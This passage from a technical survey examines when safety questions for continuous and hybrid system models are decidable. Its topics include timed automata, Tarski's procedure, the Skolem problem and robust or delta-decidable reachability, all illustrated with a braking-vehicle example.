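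Real fluids have viscosity, a form of internal friction that the *Navier–Stokes equations* take into account. This friction could wipe out the fine detail that stores the memory. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, avoid the problem by using steady flows for which the viscosity term is exactly zero, so the same flow is a solution at any viscosity. These flows also exist only in specially deformed geometries, and the deformation is generally not small. Dyhr and colleagues leave open whether a viscous flow that changes over time can compute in this way.

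*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) argues that the fluid flows do not emulate Turing machines under its own, stricter definition. This matters little for verification, because the reduction from the halting problem works whether or not the fluid counts as a computer. A stronger reason to doubt the flows' practical relevance is that none of them has both finite energy and the geometry of ordinary space.

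In 2026, AI-assisted proofs showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in ordinary space. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, reaches unlimited speed in finite time although its energy stays bounded. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster then proved blow-up without an outside force, as Tao reported in November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A guarantee that relies on these equations must therefore include an argument that the flow stays smooth, or at least within the speeds and scales at which the equations describe real fluids.

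Blow-up differs from undecidability in that it is a property of particular solutions, and a proof can establish it, as these proofs did. Undecidability concerns a whole family of questions and can occur in flows that never blow up, such as the steady ones above. In 2016, Terence Tao linked the two by suggesting that one might prove blow-up by building a computer out of fluid. The 2026 proofs instead used flows that repeat nearly the same pattern at ever smaller scales, so they do not show that blow-up is undecidable.

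They may not change engineering much either. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac reports several specialists' view that the equations were always an approximation, valid only within a limited range, and describes the blow-up scenario as too contrived to be likely in a physical system.

### Do physical systems supply what the encodings need?

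All these constructions need unlimited memory, which they get from unlimited precision or unlimited space. Blanc and Bournez explain why they need one or the other. An encoding that fits infinitely many configurations into a bounded space must place some of them arbitrarily close together, and an encoding that uses whole numbers must use arbitrarily large ones.

Neither is available in practice. Suppose the number x in the stack encoding is a position along a rail one metre long. Two stacks of 17 bits that differ only in the bottom bit are then about 10⁻¹⁰ m apart, roughly the width of an atom. Each pop also multiplies any error by 4, so after nine pops an error of one part in a million exceeds 0.25, the gap between a top bit of 0 and a top bit of 1. Whole numbers are less sensitive to errors but take up too much room. If the positions for successive numbers are a millimetre apart, a memory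 of 100 bits needs a rail about 10²⁷ m long, which is more than the width of the observable universe.

The constructions also need unlimited time, since a Turing machine may run for any number of steps before it halts. A mathematical model can sometimes fit all of these steps in before a deadline. Substituting t = tan(πu/2) compresses a system's whole future into the interval from u = 0 to u = 1, though speeds then grow without limit. Some systems with constant velocities in each region can do something similar at ordinary speeds, because the distances between switches shrink so quickly that infinitely many switches happen in a finite time. Researchers call this *Zeno behaviour*. But it again requires unlimited precision, and no physical switch works infinitely fast.

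If range and precision are both limited, only finitely many states are distinguishable. For the braking vehicle, positions up to 42 m in steps of a millimetre and speeds up to 20 m/s in steps of a centimetre per second give about 84 million combinations, which a computer can easily check. A system that moves among finitely many states by a fixed rule must eventually repeat a state, so its safety is decidable.

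The theorems still matter to a developer, because the verifier works on the model, not the vehicle. A differential equation contains exact real numbers even if the machine it describes does not. Rounding them produces a different model, and a result proved for the rounded model may be false for the original. Blanc and Bournez describe an old conjecture among verification researchers that undecidability comes only from this exactness and never occurs in "real" systems. The conjecture is not precise until noise is defined, and whether it is true depends on the definition.

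Even among exact models, those that compute may be rare. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) studies the map x → ax(1 − x), a simple model of population growth in which the parameter a sets the growth rate. The values of a for which the motion itself can perform any computation have measure zero, so the probability of choosing one at random is zero. This result covers only one family of maps and one way of reading the output, and designers do not choose parameters at random. Still, it fits the general picture that a system rarely computes unless someone builds it very carefully.

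Digital computers are the main exception, since engineers build them to store long strings of bits reliably. A world model for an AI system that writes and runs code has to include computers. Their memory is finite, so safety is decidable in principle, but they have far too many states for a verifier to check one by one. Even ten of the braking vehicles on one road have about 10⁷⁹ combined states at the resolution above. Verifying such models is feasible only if the proof does not depend on most of the state, as with the separate circuit that brakes the vehicle whatever its route planner is doing.

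## Which continuous and hybrid models can be decided exactly?

The undecidability proofs rely on models that can store unlimited data in real numbers and preserve it from one computation step to the next. Several classes of models cannot do this, and for some of these classes a single algorithm correctly decides every safety question. The decidable classes are narrow, but one of them includes the braking vehicle.

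### Clocks

In a timed automaton, the only continuous variables are clocks that run at the same rate. A switch can reset them to zero, and the conditions for switching compare them with fixed whole numbers. If the constants are fractions, a smaller unit of time turns them into whole numbers. The clocks take real values, so the automaton has infinitely many states, but Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that only finitely many differences between states matter.

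Suppose a model has two clocks, x and y, and never compares either with a number above 1. In the state x = 0.3, y = 0.7, clock y will reach 1 before x. The same is true of x = 0.1, y = 0.5, so any sequence of switches possible from one state is possible from the other, though the exact timing may differ. Alur and Dill put two states in the same *region* if their clocks agree in their whole-number parts, in which of them show exact whole numbers, and in the order of their fractional parts. Once a clock has passed the largest number the model compares it with, its reading no longer matters, so there are finitely many regions. The verifier then only has to search a finite graph for a path to an unsafe region.

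In such a grouping, called a *bisimulation*, if one state in a group can move to a second group, every state in the first group can. *On the expressiveness and decidability of o-minimal hybrid systems* (Brihaye and Michaux, 2005) describes a standard way to look for one. The procedure starts with a rough grouping and keeps splitting any group in which only some states can move to a certain other group. It ends if and only if a finite bisimulation exists.

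The number of regions grows quickly. With ten clocks and constants up to 10, the usual upper bound is about 10²³. An algorithm can avoid storing them all by following one path at a time and keeping only the current region and the step count. This is roughly why the problem, which is PSPACE-complete, needs only polynomial memory.

### Variables that run at other rates

Henzinger and colleagues extended this method to *rectangular automata*, in which each variable's rate of change stays within a fixed interval in each mode. In their example, the water in a tank falls by 2 to 4 cm per second when a valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second when it is in the other. Reachability is decidable if the model never compares two variables with different rate intervals and resets each variable whenever that variable's rate interval changes. An automaton that meets the second condition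 is called *initialised*.

A variable that always grows at rate 3 is a clock in different units, since it reaches 12 when a clock reaches 4. If the rate can be anything in an interval, two clocks can track the variable's lowest and highest possible values. Henzinger and colleagues use this idea to translate a model with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, so the problem stays in PSPACE. Without the resets, a variable's value would depend on how long it had spent at each rate. The counter machine in the previous section uses this dependence to do arithmetic.

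A real tank's water level does not reset when a valve moves, but if the controller moves the valve only when the level is exactly 10 cm, a reset to 10 cm changes nothing, and the model qualifies. A rectangular model describes the vehicle less well, because the vehicle's speed falls continuously from 20 m/s to zero while it brakes. The model can only limit the speed to between 0 and 20 m/s for 4 seconds, so the modeled vehicle can travel 80 m and hit the wall.

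### Richer motion with less memory

*O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry, 2000) allows much more varied motion but requires stricter resets. At every switch, each continuous variable takes a new value from a fixed set, regardless of its previous value, so a verifier can study the motion in each mode separately.

The motion must also be *o-minimal*, meaning that the formulas describing it can define only sets of numbers made up of finitely many points and intervals. Formulas built from polynomials meet this condition, even with the exponential function added. The sine function over all real numbers does not, because sin x = 0 has infinitely many separate solutions. If the motion is o-minimal, a trajectory can cross a region's border only finitely many times. Brihaye and Michaux write each trajectory as a word, such as ABA for one that goes from region A to B and back.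 They build a finite bisimulation from these words, of which only finitely many occur.

Even when a finite bisimulation exists, an algorithm can find it only if it can decide whether formulas about the motion are true. This is possible for formulas with polynomials, but it is still an open question for formulas that also include exponentials. A finite bisimulation is not always necessary, however. Casagrande, Piazza and Mishra, in *Semi-Algebraic Constant Reset Hybrid Automata*, describe a class of polynomial models that lacks finite bisimulations but still has a decision procedure for reachability.

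A vehicle keeps its position and speed when it starts to brake, so its model cannot reset these values at that switch. *Verification of Bounded Discrete Horizon Hybrid Automata* shows that a model with o-minimal motion does not need such resets if the number of switches is bounded. The vehicle switches from driving to braking and then to standing still, and its position is a polynomial function of time in each mode. Its model therefore belongs to this class, and the vehicle's safety is decidable if an algorithm can decide statements about polynomials.

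### Tarski's procedure

After driving for s seconds and braking for t seconds, the vehicle is at position 20s + 20t − 2.5t². If braking starts within the first 0.09 seconds, the vehicle is unsafe exactly when some s between 0 and 0.09 and some t between 0 and 4 make this position at least 42. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides this statement and every other one that combines polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not", and "for all" and "there exists" over the real numbers.

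Tarski's algorithm uses *quantifier elimination*, which removes the variables bound by "for all" or "there exists" one at a time. For example, "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c, which does not contain x. The general method works because a finite list of polynomials in x can change sign only at finitely many roots. Arithmetic on the coefficients determines the number of roots and the signs between them, without computing the roots. A claim about infinitely many values of x thus becomes a finite combination of conditions on the other variables. For the vehicle, eliminating t leaves the condition s ≥ 0.1. No s between 0 and 0.09 satisfies it, so the vehicle is safe.

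Tarski's original method is too slow to use. George Collins published a much faster one in 1975, but its running time is still doubly exponential in the number of variables, and later work showed that no method of quantifier elimination can avoid this in the worst case. If a method took 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n variables, five variables would take about four billion steps and ten would take about 10³⁰⁸. The hardest statements alternate many times between "for all" and "there exists". Safety questions often need only one of the two, and these can be decided with polynomial memory, though the running time can still be exponential.

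### Checking a proposed boundary

Tarski's procedure can also help when the equations of motion are polynomial but their solutions are not. A region is *invariant* if no run that starts inside it ever leaves. If an invariant region contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for all time. Jiang Liu, Naijun Zhan and Hengjun Zhao showed in 2011 that an algorithm can decide whether a given region is invariant if polynomials describe both the region and the motion. André Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan later gave a short list of axioms that is enough to prove every true invariance claim of this kind and refute every false one.

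Suppose the region consists of the states where a polynomial g is at least 0. A run can leave only through the boundary, where g = 0, so the verifier checks the rate of change g′ there. If g′ is positive, the run moves inwards, and if it is negative, the run leaves. If g′ is zero, the verifier checks the sign of the second derivative, then the third if that is also zero, and so on. Finitely many checks are enough, because for any polynomial system one can compute a number N such that if the first N derivatives are zero at a point, all later ones are zero too, and the run stays on the boundary. Whether a run can leave the region can therefore be written as a finite statement about polynomials, which Tarski's procedure decides.

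For the braking vehicle, let g = 10(42 − p) − v². Since p′ = v and v′ = −5, g′ = −10v + 10v = 0. At the start g = 420 − 400 = 20, so g stays at 20 and p can never exceed 40. With air resistance, the equation becomes v′ = −5 − kv² for some positive k, and g′ becomes 2kv³, which is never negative while the vehicle moves forward. The proof therefore still works without solving the new equation. While the vehicle is still driving at 20 m/s, g′ = −200 and g reaches zero after 0.1 seconds, which is again the last moment when braking can prevent a collision.

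This is consistent with the result that safety is undecidable for polynomial systems in general, because someone first has to propose the region. Some safe systems may have no suitable region that polynomials can describe.

### Linear systems and the Skolem problem

Dantam and Pouly note that one can decide in polynomial time whether a linear system with no outside input ever reaches a given point. But the unsafe set is rarely a single point. If it is a plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the question for discrete-time systems becomes the *Skolem problem*, which has been open for almost 90 years.

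The Skolem problem is to decide whether a sequence of integers contains a zero, given that each term is a fixed linear combination of the k terms before it. The number k is the *order* of the sequence. For example, the rule uₙ₊₂ = 2uₙ₊₁ − 5uₙ, starting from 1, 1, gives 1, 1, −3, −11, −7, 41, 117, 29, −527 and so on. The signs follow no repeating pattern, but no term is zero, because the rule and the odd starting values make every term odd. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) points out that the Skolem problem is equivalent to deciding whether a simple program loop with linear instructions ever stops.

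Any such sequence has only finitely many zeros apart from those that recur at regular intervals. But the known proofs do not show how to compute where the last of these zeros could be, so they do not tell us when a search can stop. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) reports that the problem is decidable up to order 4 and open at order 5. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that a randomised algorithm can solve the order 4 case in polynomial time for sequences of fractions, with a small chance of error. *Higher Kloosterman sums in finite semi-simple algebras* (2026) reports that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary orders.

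Most safety limits lead to a question at least as hard as the Skolem problem. A rule such as p < 42 makes every state on one side of a plane unsafe, so the verifier must decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative. An algorithm for this *positivity problem* would also solve the Skolem problem, because an integer uₙ is zero exactly when uₙ² − 1 is negative.

*Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) still describes the Skolem problem as open, although AI-assisted proofs settled several other famous problems that year. Luca and colleagues show that it would be decidable if gaps between certain prime numbers are as small as number theorists expect, at most about (log p)² near a prime p. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, gives only the weaker bound of about √p · log p. Near 10¹⁸, ignoring constant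 factors, the weaker bound is about 40 billion and the expected one is about 1,700.

Even a proof of the stronger bound would be of little practical use by itself, because the algorithm would check every term up to index exp(exp(10H log H)), where H is the largest number in the description of the sequence. For H = 12, this index has about 10¹²⁹ digits.

These difficulties matter less for a well-designed controller. Engineers usually make linear systems *stable*, so that every disturbance dies away. If the resting state is a positive distance from the unsafe set, the verifier can compute a time after which the system stays too close to rest to become unsafe. For a system that moves in steps, it then only has to check finitely many states. The hard cases are systems that keep oscillating or growing.

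### Continuous time and Schanuel's conjecture

In continuous time, solutions of linear systems contain exponentials, sines and cosines. *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2023) studies the problem of deciding whether such a solution ever equals zero, and notes that this is open even for a bounded interval of time. The difficulty is that a solution may touch zero without crossing it, and computing its minimum ever more accurately cannot show that the minimum is exactly zero. *The continuous Skolem-Pisot problem* (Bell, 2010) proves that deciding whether a solution stays nonnegative is NP-hard.

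*Schanuel's conjecture* would remove part of this difficulty. It states that if k complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ have no linear relation with rational coefficients, then at least k of the 2k numbers β₁, …, βₖ, e^β₁, …, e^βₖ have no polynomial relation with rational coefficients. Roughly, exponentials satisfy no unexpected equations, so when an expression is zero, an algorithm can find an algebraic reason. Chonev and colleagues show that if the conjecture is true, the problem is decidable on any bounded interval, and over unlimited time for equations up to order 8. For unlimited time and order 9 or higher, a solution would also require a major advance in understanding how closely fractions can approximate certain irrational numbers.

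Number theorists widely believe Schanuel's conjecture, but *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) still treats it as unproved. A developer may still be able to rely on the algorithms that depend on it. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* that most of these algorithms need the conjecture only to guarantee that they halt. If one of those halts, its answer is correct whether or not the conjecture is true.

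### Power grids, epidemics and traffic

World models for advanced AI would have to cover much larger systems, and usually only parts of these systems fit a decidable class. In a power grid, a relay that disconnects a line after a fixed delay is easy to describe as a timed automaton. The generators are harder, because their equations contain the sines of differences between their angles of rotation. Adding variables can turn these equations into polynomials, which makes it decidable whether a proposed safe region is invariant. But a large grid has hundreds of generators, so there are far too many variables for Tarski's procedure to be practical in general.

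Simple epidemic models are already polynomial. Let S be the share of people who can still catch a disease and I the share infected, with S′ = −bSI and I′ = bSI − cI, where b is the infection rate and c the recovery rate. Once S is at most c/b, infections cannot rise, so the region with S ≤ c/b and I ≤ 1% is invariant. A lockdown lowers b but does not reset S or I, so a model with repeated lockdowns is outside the classes that rely on resets.

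Traffic models have a similar problem. A rectangular automaton can model a pedestrian who walks at 0 to 2 m/s and a car with a fixed range of speeds. But a collision depends on the distance between them, and models in the decidable class cannot compare two variables with different rate intervals. It may be possible to verify the timing of the traffic lights exactly, but not whether the car ever hits the pedestrian.

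If a model fits a decidable class, the verifier gives an exact yes or no that covers every run of the model for all time. For the vehicle, the verifier shows that no run that starts at 20 m/s, 42 m from the wall, and begins braking within 0.09 seconds ever reaches the wall. This guarantee applies to a model in which the brakes always deliver exactly 5 m/s². A developer who adds a wet road, a gearbox or a pedestrian has to check whether the new model still belongs to a decidable class.

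## Does tolerating small errors restore decidability?

No real brake delivers exactly 5 m/s², so a proof about a model with exact numbers is useful only if it still holds under small deviations. Whether the vehicle's safety proof does depends on where the wall is. Suppose the wall is exactly 40 m ahead and the specification allows the vehicle to touch it at zero speed, so only positions beyond 40 m are unsafe. In the exact model, the vehicle stops at 40 m and is safe. But any weakening of the brakes makes it unsafe. A loss of just 0.001 m/s², for example, increases the stopping distance to 40.008 m. If the wall is 42 m ahead, the brakes can lose almost 0.24 m/s² and the vehicle still stops in time.

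Like the vehicle at 40 m, the stack encoding has no margin for error, because even a tiny disturbance eventually corrupts the stored digits. If the state space is closed and bounded, an algorithm can decide safety for all systems that do have some margin, like the vehicle at 42 m. However, the algorithm may be very slow, and no general method can determine in advance whether a system has a margin.

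### Perturbed reachability

In a system that moves in steps, a rule f gives the next state. For a positive number ε, the *ε-perturbed* system can move from a state x to any state within distance ε of f(x). The verifier has to cover every sequence of disturbances, including one that pushes the system in the same direction at every step. If the system instead follows a differential equation, the disturbance changes its velocity by up to ε at every moment.

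A smaller ε allows fewer runs, but the undisturbed runs always remain possible. *Perturbed reachability* is the question of whether the system can enter the unsafe set for every positive ε. A system is *robustly safe* if, for some positive ε, it cannot enter the unsafe set. A system is *fragile* if its exact model is safe but arbitrarily small disturbances can make it unsafe, as with the vehicle at 40 m.

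According to Bournez and Campagnolo, Martin Fränzle showed in 1999 that safety is decidable on a bounded state space if one leaves out the fragile systems. The idea is that a bounded space cannot contain infinitely many states that are all at least ε apart, so a disturbance of size ε blurs the infinitely many states into finitely many groups.

Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani reached a similar result in 2001 for several classes of systems by comparing exact with perturbed reachability. They defined a perturbed Turing machine, in which the disturbance can change any symbol more than n cells away from the cell being read, so a larger n means a smaller disturbance. If a machine halts on every input, each run uses only finitely many cells, and a large enough n leaves its result unchanged.

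Robust safety is a strict condition because the disturbance never stops. Once the vehicle has parked 2 m from the wall, a push of 1 mm per step would move it into the wall after 2,000 steps, and a smaller push would do the same over more steps. The parked vehicle is therefore fragile under this definition, although friction would hold a real one in place. To avoid this, the model is assumed from here on to end the run when the vehicle stops. Systems that correct their own errors don't need this rule.

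### Simulation and a shrinking grid

Blanc and Bournez prove decidability for a broad class of systems. They assume that the states form a closed, bounded box and that one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed number L. For example, suppose a cruise controller halves the error in the vehicle's speed every second, so that L = 1/2. The error starts at 1 m/s, and errors of 1.2 m/s or more are unsafe.

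The algorithm runs two searches in parallel:

- The first search simulates the exact system step by step. If the system is unsafe, the search finds the violation after finitely many steps and halts.
- The second search covers the box with finitely many overlapping cells of radius δ. From a cell with centre c, it draws an arrow to every cell that comes within (L + 1)δ of f(c). The Lδ allows for the other states in the cell, and the extra δ allows for a disturbance. It then looks for a path of arrows from the starting state to the unsafe set. If there is none, the system is safe even under disturbances of up to δ, and the search halts. If there is one, it may exist only because the cells are too coarse, so the search halves δ and tries again.

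For the cruise controller, cells of radius 0.5 or 0.25 m/s are too coarse, because the cell around the starting error of 1 m/s contains unsafe errors. With a radius of 0.125 m/s, the starting cell covers errors from 0.875 to 1.125 m/s, and no later cell extends above 0.875 m/s. The search halts after visiting 11 cells without finding a path to 1.2 m/s, so the error never reaches that value, however long the controller runs.

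The second search halts for every robustly safe system. Suppose a system is safe under disturbances of up to ε. If δ is a small enough fraction of ε, then whenever an arrow leads from one cell to another, a disturbance of at most ε can take the system from any point in the first cell to any point in the second. Every path of arrows then corresponds to a possible run of the ε-perturbed system. All such runs are safe, so no path reaches the unsafe set.

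So the algorithm gives the right answer for every unsafe system and every robustly safe one. It runs forever only on fragile systems, where the simulation never finds a violation but every grid, however fine, contains a path to the unsafe set. The vehicle at 40 m is an example, although Tarski's procedure can decide that case because the vehicle's position is a polynomial function of time.

When the second search succeeds, the cells it visited form an invariant region with no unsafe states, and even a step disturbed by up to δ cannot leave it. A separate program can check this evidence cell by cell. The region serves the same purpose as a barrier function, a formula that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

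Blanc and Bournez extend the argument to differential equations and hybrid systems, provided an algorithm can build suitable grids for the motion. If a simulation can only approximate states, Blanc and Bournez also exclude runs that touch the edge of the target region without entering it, because no finite precision can settle those cases.

### Answers with a tolerance

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, show that a safety-checking algorithm can always halt if it may reject systems that are only just safe. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and the algorithm returns a *delta-decision*, which is either "safe" or "unsafe once the model is perturbed by at most δ". The answer "safe" holds for the unperturbed model. If a system is safe by a margin smaller than δ, either answer counts as correct.

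The method starts from a sentence about real numbers in which every variable has a bounded range. If braking starts within the first 0.09 seconds and the wall is at 42 m, the vehicle is safe when

42 − (20s + 20t − 2.5t²) > 0

for every driving time s from 0 to 0.09 and every braking time t from 0 to 4. The algorithm turns the sentence into a single number by replacing "for all" and "and" with a minimum, and "there exists" and "or" with a maximum. Here the number is the smallest gap between the vehicle and the wall, 42 − 41.8 = 0.2 m. The vehicle is safe exactly when this number is positive.

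An algorithm can compute such a number as accurately as required, but it cannot always tell whether the number is slightly positive or exactly zero. A delta-decision avoids this problem. With δ = 0.1, the algorithm computes the number to within 0.025 and compares the result with 0.05:

- If the result is at least 0.05, the true number is above 0.025, so the vehicle is safe.
- If the result is below 0.05, the true number is below 0.075, so the vehicle would fail if the specification required a gap of 0.1 m.

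In the example, the result is at least 0.175, so the answer is "safe". If the wall were at 41.8 m, the true number would be 0, and the algorithm would report that the vehicle is unsafe within the tolerance.

If formulas can contain the sine function, no algorithm can decide every sentence of the form "there exist x, y, … such that …", because sines can be used to define the whole numbers and so encode the halting problem. The delta-decision version with bounded ranges is decidable, and is NP-complete. It becomes PSPACE-complete if formulas can also contain solutions of differential equations and mix "for all" with "there exists". Gao and colleagues note that the tolerance and the bounded ranges are both necessary, since the problem is undecidable if either is dropped.

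Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, apply the method to hybrid systems with limits on the number of switches and the time spent in each mode. Even with these limits, exact reachability is undecidable for some simple classes. Their tool, dReach, took 3 to 14 seconds to answer questions about a quadcopter model with three switches, and 135 seconds for a model of heart rhythm with 23 switches. But it did not finish in a reasonable time on a system with only three variables that another tool handled efficiently. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially.

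The tolerance δ has no fixed physical meaning, because it applies to the numbers in the formulas. If the specification is 42 − p > 0 with p in metres, a tolerance of 0.1 means 10 cm. If someone rewrites it in millimetres as 42,000 − p > 0, the same tolerance means 0.1 mm. A regulator who receives a certificate with "δ = 0.1" therefore needs the formulas to know how much error it covers.

A third option is to require exact answers but let the algorithm run forever on fragile systems. Safety is *quasi-decidable* if some such algorithm halts with the right answer on every robust system. Stefan Ratschan proved in 2014 that safety is quasi-decidable for nonlinear hybrid systems, as Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) note in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*. The two parallel searches above form one such algorithm. For questions with bounded ranges, another repeats a delta-decision with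 δ = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, checking each time both whether the system is safe and whether it is unsafe. In practice, a developer would stop the search after a fixed time and record the result as "not proved".

### The cost of a robust answer

A smaller margin requires a finer grid, which takes more computation. Blanc and Bournez call a system *polynomially robust* if a disturbance of 2^−q(n) never changes the answer, where n is the number of bits needed to write down the starting and target states and q is some polynomial. They prove that reachability for such systems is in PSPACE.

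Their algorithm cannot store the whole grid. If q(n) = 100, the cells have a radius of about 10⁻³⁰, so even one variable with a range of 1 needs about 10³⁰ of them. But the algorithm can name a single cell with about 100 bits per variable. To test whether a path of at most 2ᵗ steps connects two cells, it tries every cell as a possible midpoint and tests the two halves in turn, reusing the same memory. It applies the same method to each half, so it stores at most about t midpoints at a time. The search can take an enormous amount of time.

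A fundamentally more efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. A dynamical system can simulate a Turing machine whose memory is polynomial in the size of its input by encoding that memory in real numbers as stacks. The encoding needs only enough precision to distinguish the machine's finitely many memory contents, so the system is polynomially robust. Deciding reachability for this system is as hard as predicting the machine. Blanc and Bournez use this argument to show that deciding reachability for some piecewise-affine maps is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves matching hardness results for systems over the real numbers, in both discrete and continuous time.

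These results rely on margins far too small to matter in engineering. A stack of 50 bits, for example, requires a precision of about 10⁻³⁰. For a margin of a millimetre, the main obstacle is the number of variables, since each new variable multiplies the number of cells.

One can limit the length of a run as well as the precision. Blanc and Bournez show that reachability takes polynomial time if the answer depends only on the part of a run up to some polynomial length. The braking vehicle meets this condition because its run ends after 40 m, but a controller that may fail only after an exponentially long run does not.

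### Strict inequalities instead of a tolerance

Abou El Wafa and Platzer avoid choosing a tolerance by restricting what the specification can express. They use *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for proofs about programs that combine assignments, choices, loops and differential equations. In this language, a reachability statement is true if some run of a program ends in a state with a given property, and a safety statement is true if every run does.

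The restricted version requires strict inequalities (<, >) in the statement to be proved and non-strict ones (≤, ≥) in the assumptions. If p < 42 is true in some state, it is also true in all nearby states, whereas −x² ≥ x² is true only when x is exactly 0. The same rule prevents the controller in a reachability statement from testing whether the speed is exactly 20 m/s. It can still test whether the speed is between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s, which is closer to what a real sensor can do.

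The main theorem is that every true reachability statement in the restricted language has a proof, and that a computer search will eventually find it. An example of a reachability statement is that, for every starting speed from 10 to 20 m/s, the vehicle can slow to less than 0.1 m/s before travelling 42 m. Such a statement may involve unlimited time and any number of loop repetitions. If it is false, the search may never end.

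The proof uses the strict inequalities in three ways. If some real number makes a claim true, a nearby fraction does too, so the proof can use the fraction instead. If a loop eventually reaches its goal from every starting state in a bounded range, one fixed number of repetitions is enough for all of them. Strict inequalities also leave a margin around the goal, so the proof can replace the solution of a differential equation with many short straight steps, as long as the total error stays within that margin.

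But the theorem does not cover safety for all time. It applies to a safety statement only if the program has no loops and its continuous motion is bounded in space and time. Loops are a problem because a program that sets x to 0 and then repeats "add 1 to x" any number of times can end with any whole number, so a safety statement about it is a claim about all whole numbers. Such claims include "this polynomial equation has no whole-number solution". Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can list all the true claims of this kind, so no proof system can prove them all.

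Strict inequalities do not help here. Suppose P is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. If P(x) is not zero for a whole number x, then P(x)² is at least 1. So P has no whole-number zero exactly when P(x)² > 1/2 for every whole number x. This inequality is strict, and when it holds, it holds by a margin of at least 1/2, but it is still difficult to check because there are infinitely many values of x.

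For the vehicle, the theorem covers a single 4-second stop but not a controller that reads its sensors every 0.1 seconds for an unlimited time, even though that controller may be easy to prove safe by other means. This limit is consistent with the grid argument, which does cover unlimited time, because the values of a counter in a bounded space must lie ever closer together, and a disturbance then makes them indistinguishable.

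### Computation that survives noise

How much a system can compute under noise depends on the space it has. In a bounded space, noise of a fixed size limits the system's memory. Bournez and Campagnolo describe a 1998 result by Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen, who added bounded random noise to a wide range of analog computers that work in steps. If such a computer must give the right answer with a probability that stays clearly above one half, it is no more powerful than a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Gaussian noise and other common kinds that can occasionally push the state very far limit the computer further, so that its answer can depend only on a fixed number of its most recent inputs.

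In an unbounded state space, noise does not necessarily limit a system's memory. The polynomial differential equations of Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu, which correct errors by rounding, still simulate a Turing machine after small changes to the starting point or the equations. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) shows that such robust simulation is possible with one variable in a system that moves in steps and with two in a differential equation. Robustness therefore does not restore decidability in general when the state space is unbounded.

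A world model has an unbounded state space if it contains a quantity with no upper limit, such as the total distance a vehicle has travelled or the number of requests a server has handled. A developer can often remove or limit such a quantity. If safety depends on a quantity that has been limited, the proof applies only until the quantity reaches its limit.

Another definition of robustness fails to restore decidability for hybrid systems. It requires a system that accepts a run to accept every run close enough to it. Bournez and Campagnolo report that Gupta, Henzinger and Jagadeesan used this definition for timed automata in 1997, and that Henzinger and Raskin proved in 2000 that the main verification problems for hybrid systems remain undecidable under it. According to *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020), Henzinger and Raskin were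 motivated by the possibility that undecidability might come only from encodings that require a perfectly accurate run. Because the definition rules out those encodings, the 2020 paper presents their result as more convincing evidence that the difficulty is intrinsic to hybrid systems. It also proves a similar result for systems with random delays.

Perturbed reachability uses the same ε at every step of every run, whereas the definition based on nearby runs allows a different distance for each run, and that distance can shrink without limit as the encoded memory grows. A developer who hears that safety is "decidable for robust systems" therefore needs to know which definition applies. Perturbed reachability is a better fit for physical noise, which usually has some minimum size.

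### Finding the margin

If exact safety is undecidable for a class of systems, no algorithm can always tell whether a system in that class is fragile. With such an algorithm, we could decide safety exactly by answering "safe" for fragile systems, which are safe by definition, and running the two parallel searches on all others, where the searches always halt. Gao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their sentences.

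Adding a known amount of noise to the model does not solve this problem either, because any exact question about the noisy model has its own boundary. Suppose the wall is at 42 m, touching it at zero speed is allowed, and the model lets braking deceleration fall by up to 5/21 m/s² (about 0.238). In the worst case the vehicle stops exactly at the wall, so the noisy model is also fragile.

A developer learns about the margin by running the search. If it halts with "safe", the final δ is a disturbance that the system provably tolerates. If it is still running after a week, the system may be fragile, robust with a very small margin, or unsafe in a way that takes a long time to appear. The developer can make a "safe" result more likely by designing for a large margin from the start, for instance by having a vehicle brake earlier than necessary.

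Engineers lose little by giving up on fragile systems. Gao and colleagues argue that a system which fails under a reasonably small δ should count as unsafe anyway, because no physical system can avoid slight disturbances. This argument is convincing as long as δ is at least as large as the real errors. A wet road that halves the braking rate doubles the stopping distance to 80 m, which is more than a slight disturbance, so the developer would have to include it in the model explicitly.

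A successful grid search guarantees that no run of the model from the given starting state ever enters the unsafe set, even if every step is off by up to δ. A delta-decision of "safe" guarantees that the exact model avoids the unsafe set for a limited time and number of switches, but it does not by itself show that the system tolerates a disturbance of δ. For the vehicle, the tolerance can be calculated directly. If it starts at 20 m/s, 42 m from the wall, and brakes at once, it stops in time as long as the brakes always deliver at least 4.8 m/s². If braking may start up to 0.09 seconds late, the brakes must deliver at least 4.98 m/s², because the delay uses up most of the margin.

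## What does a bounded time horizon buy?

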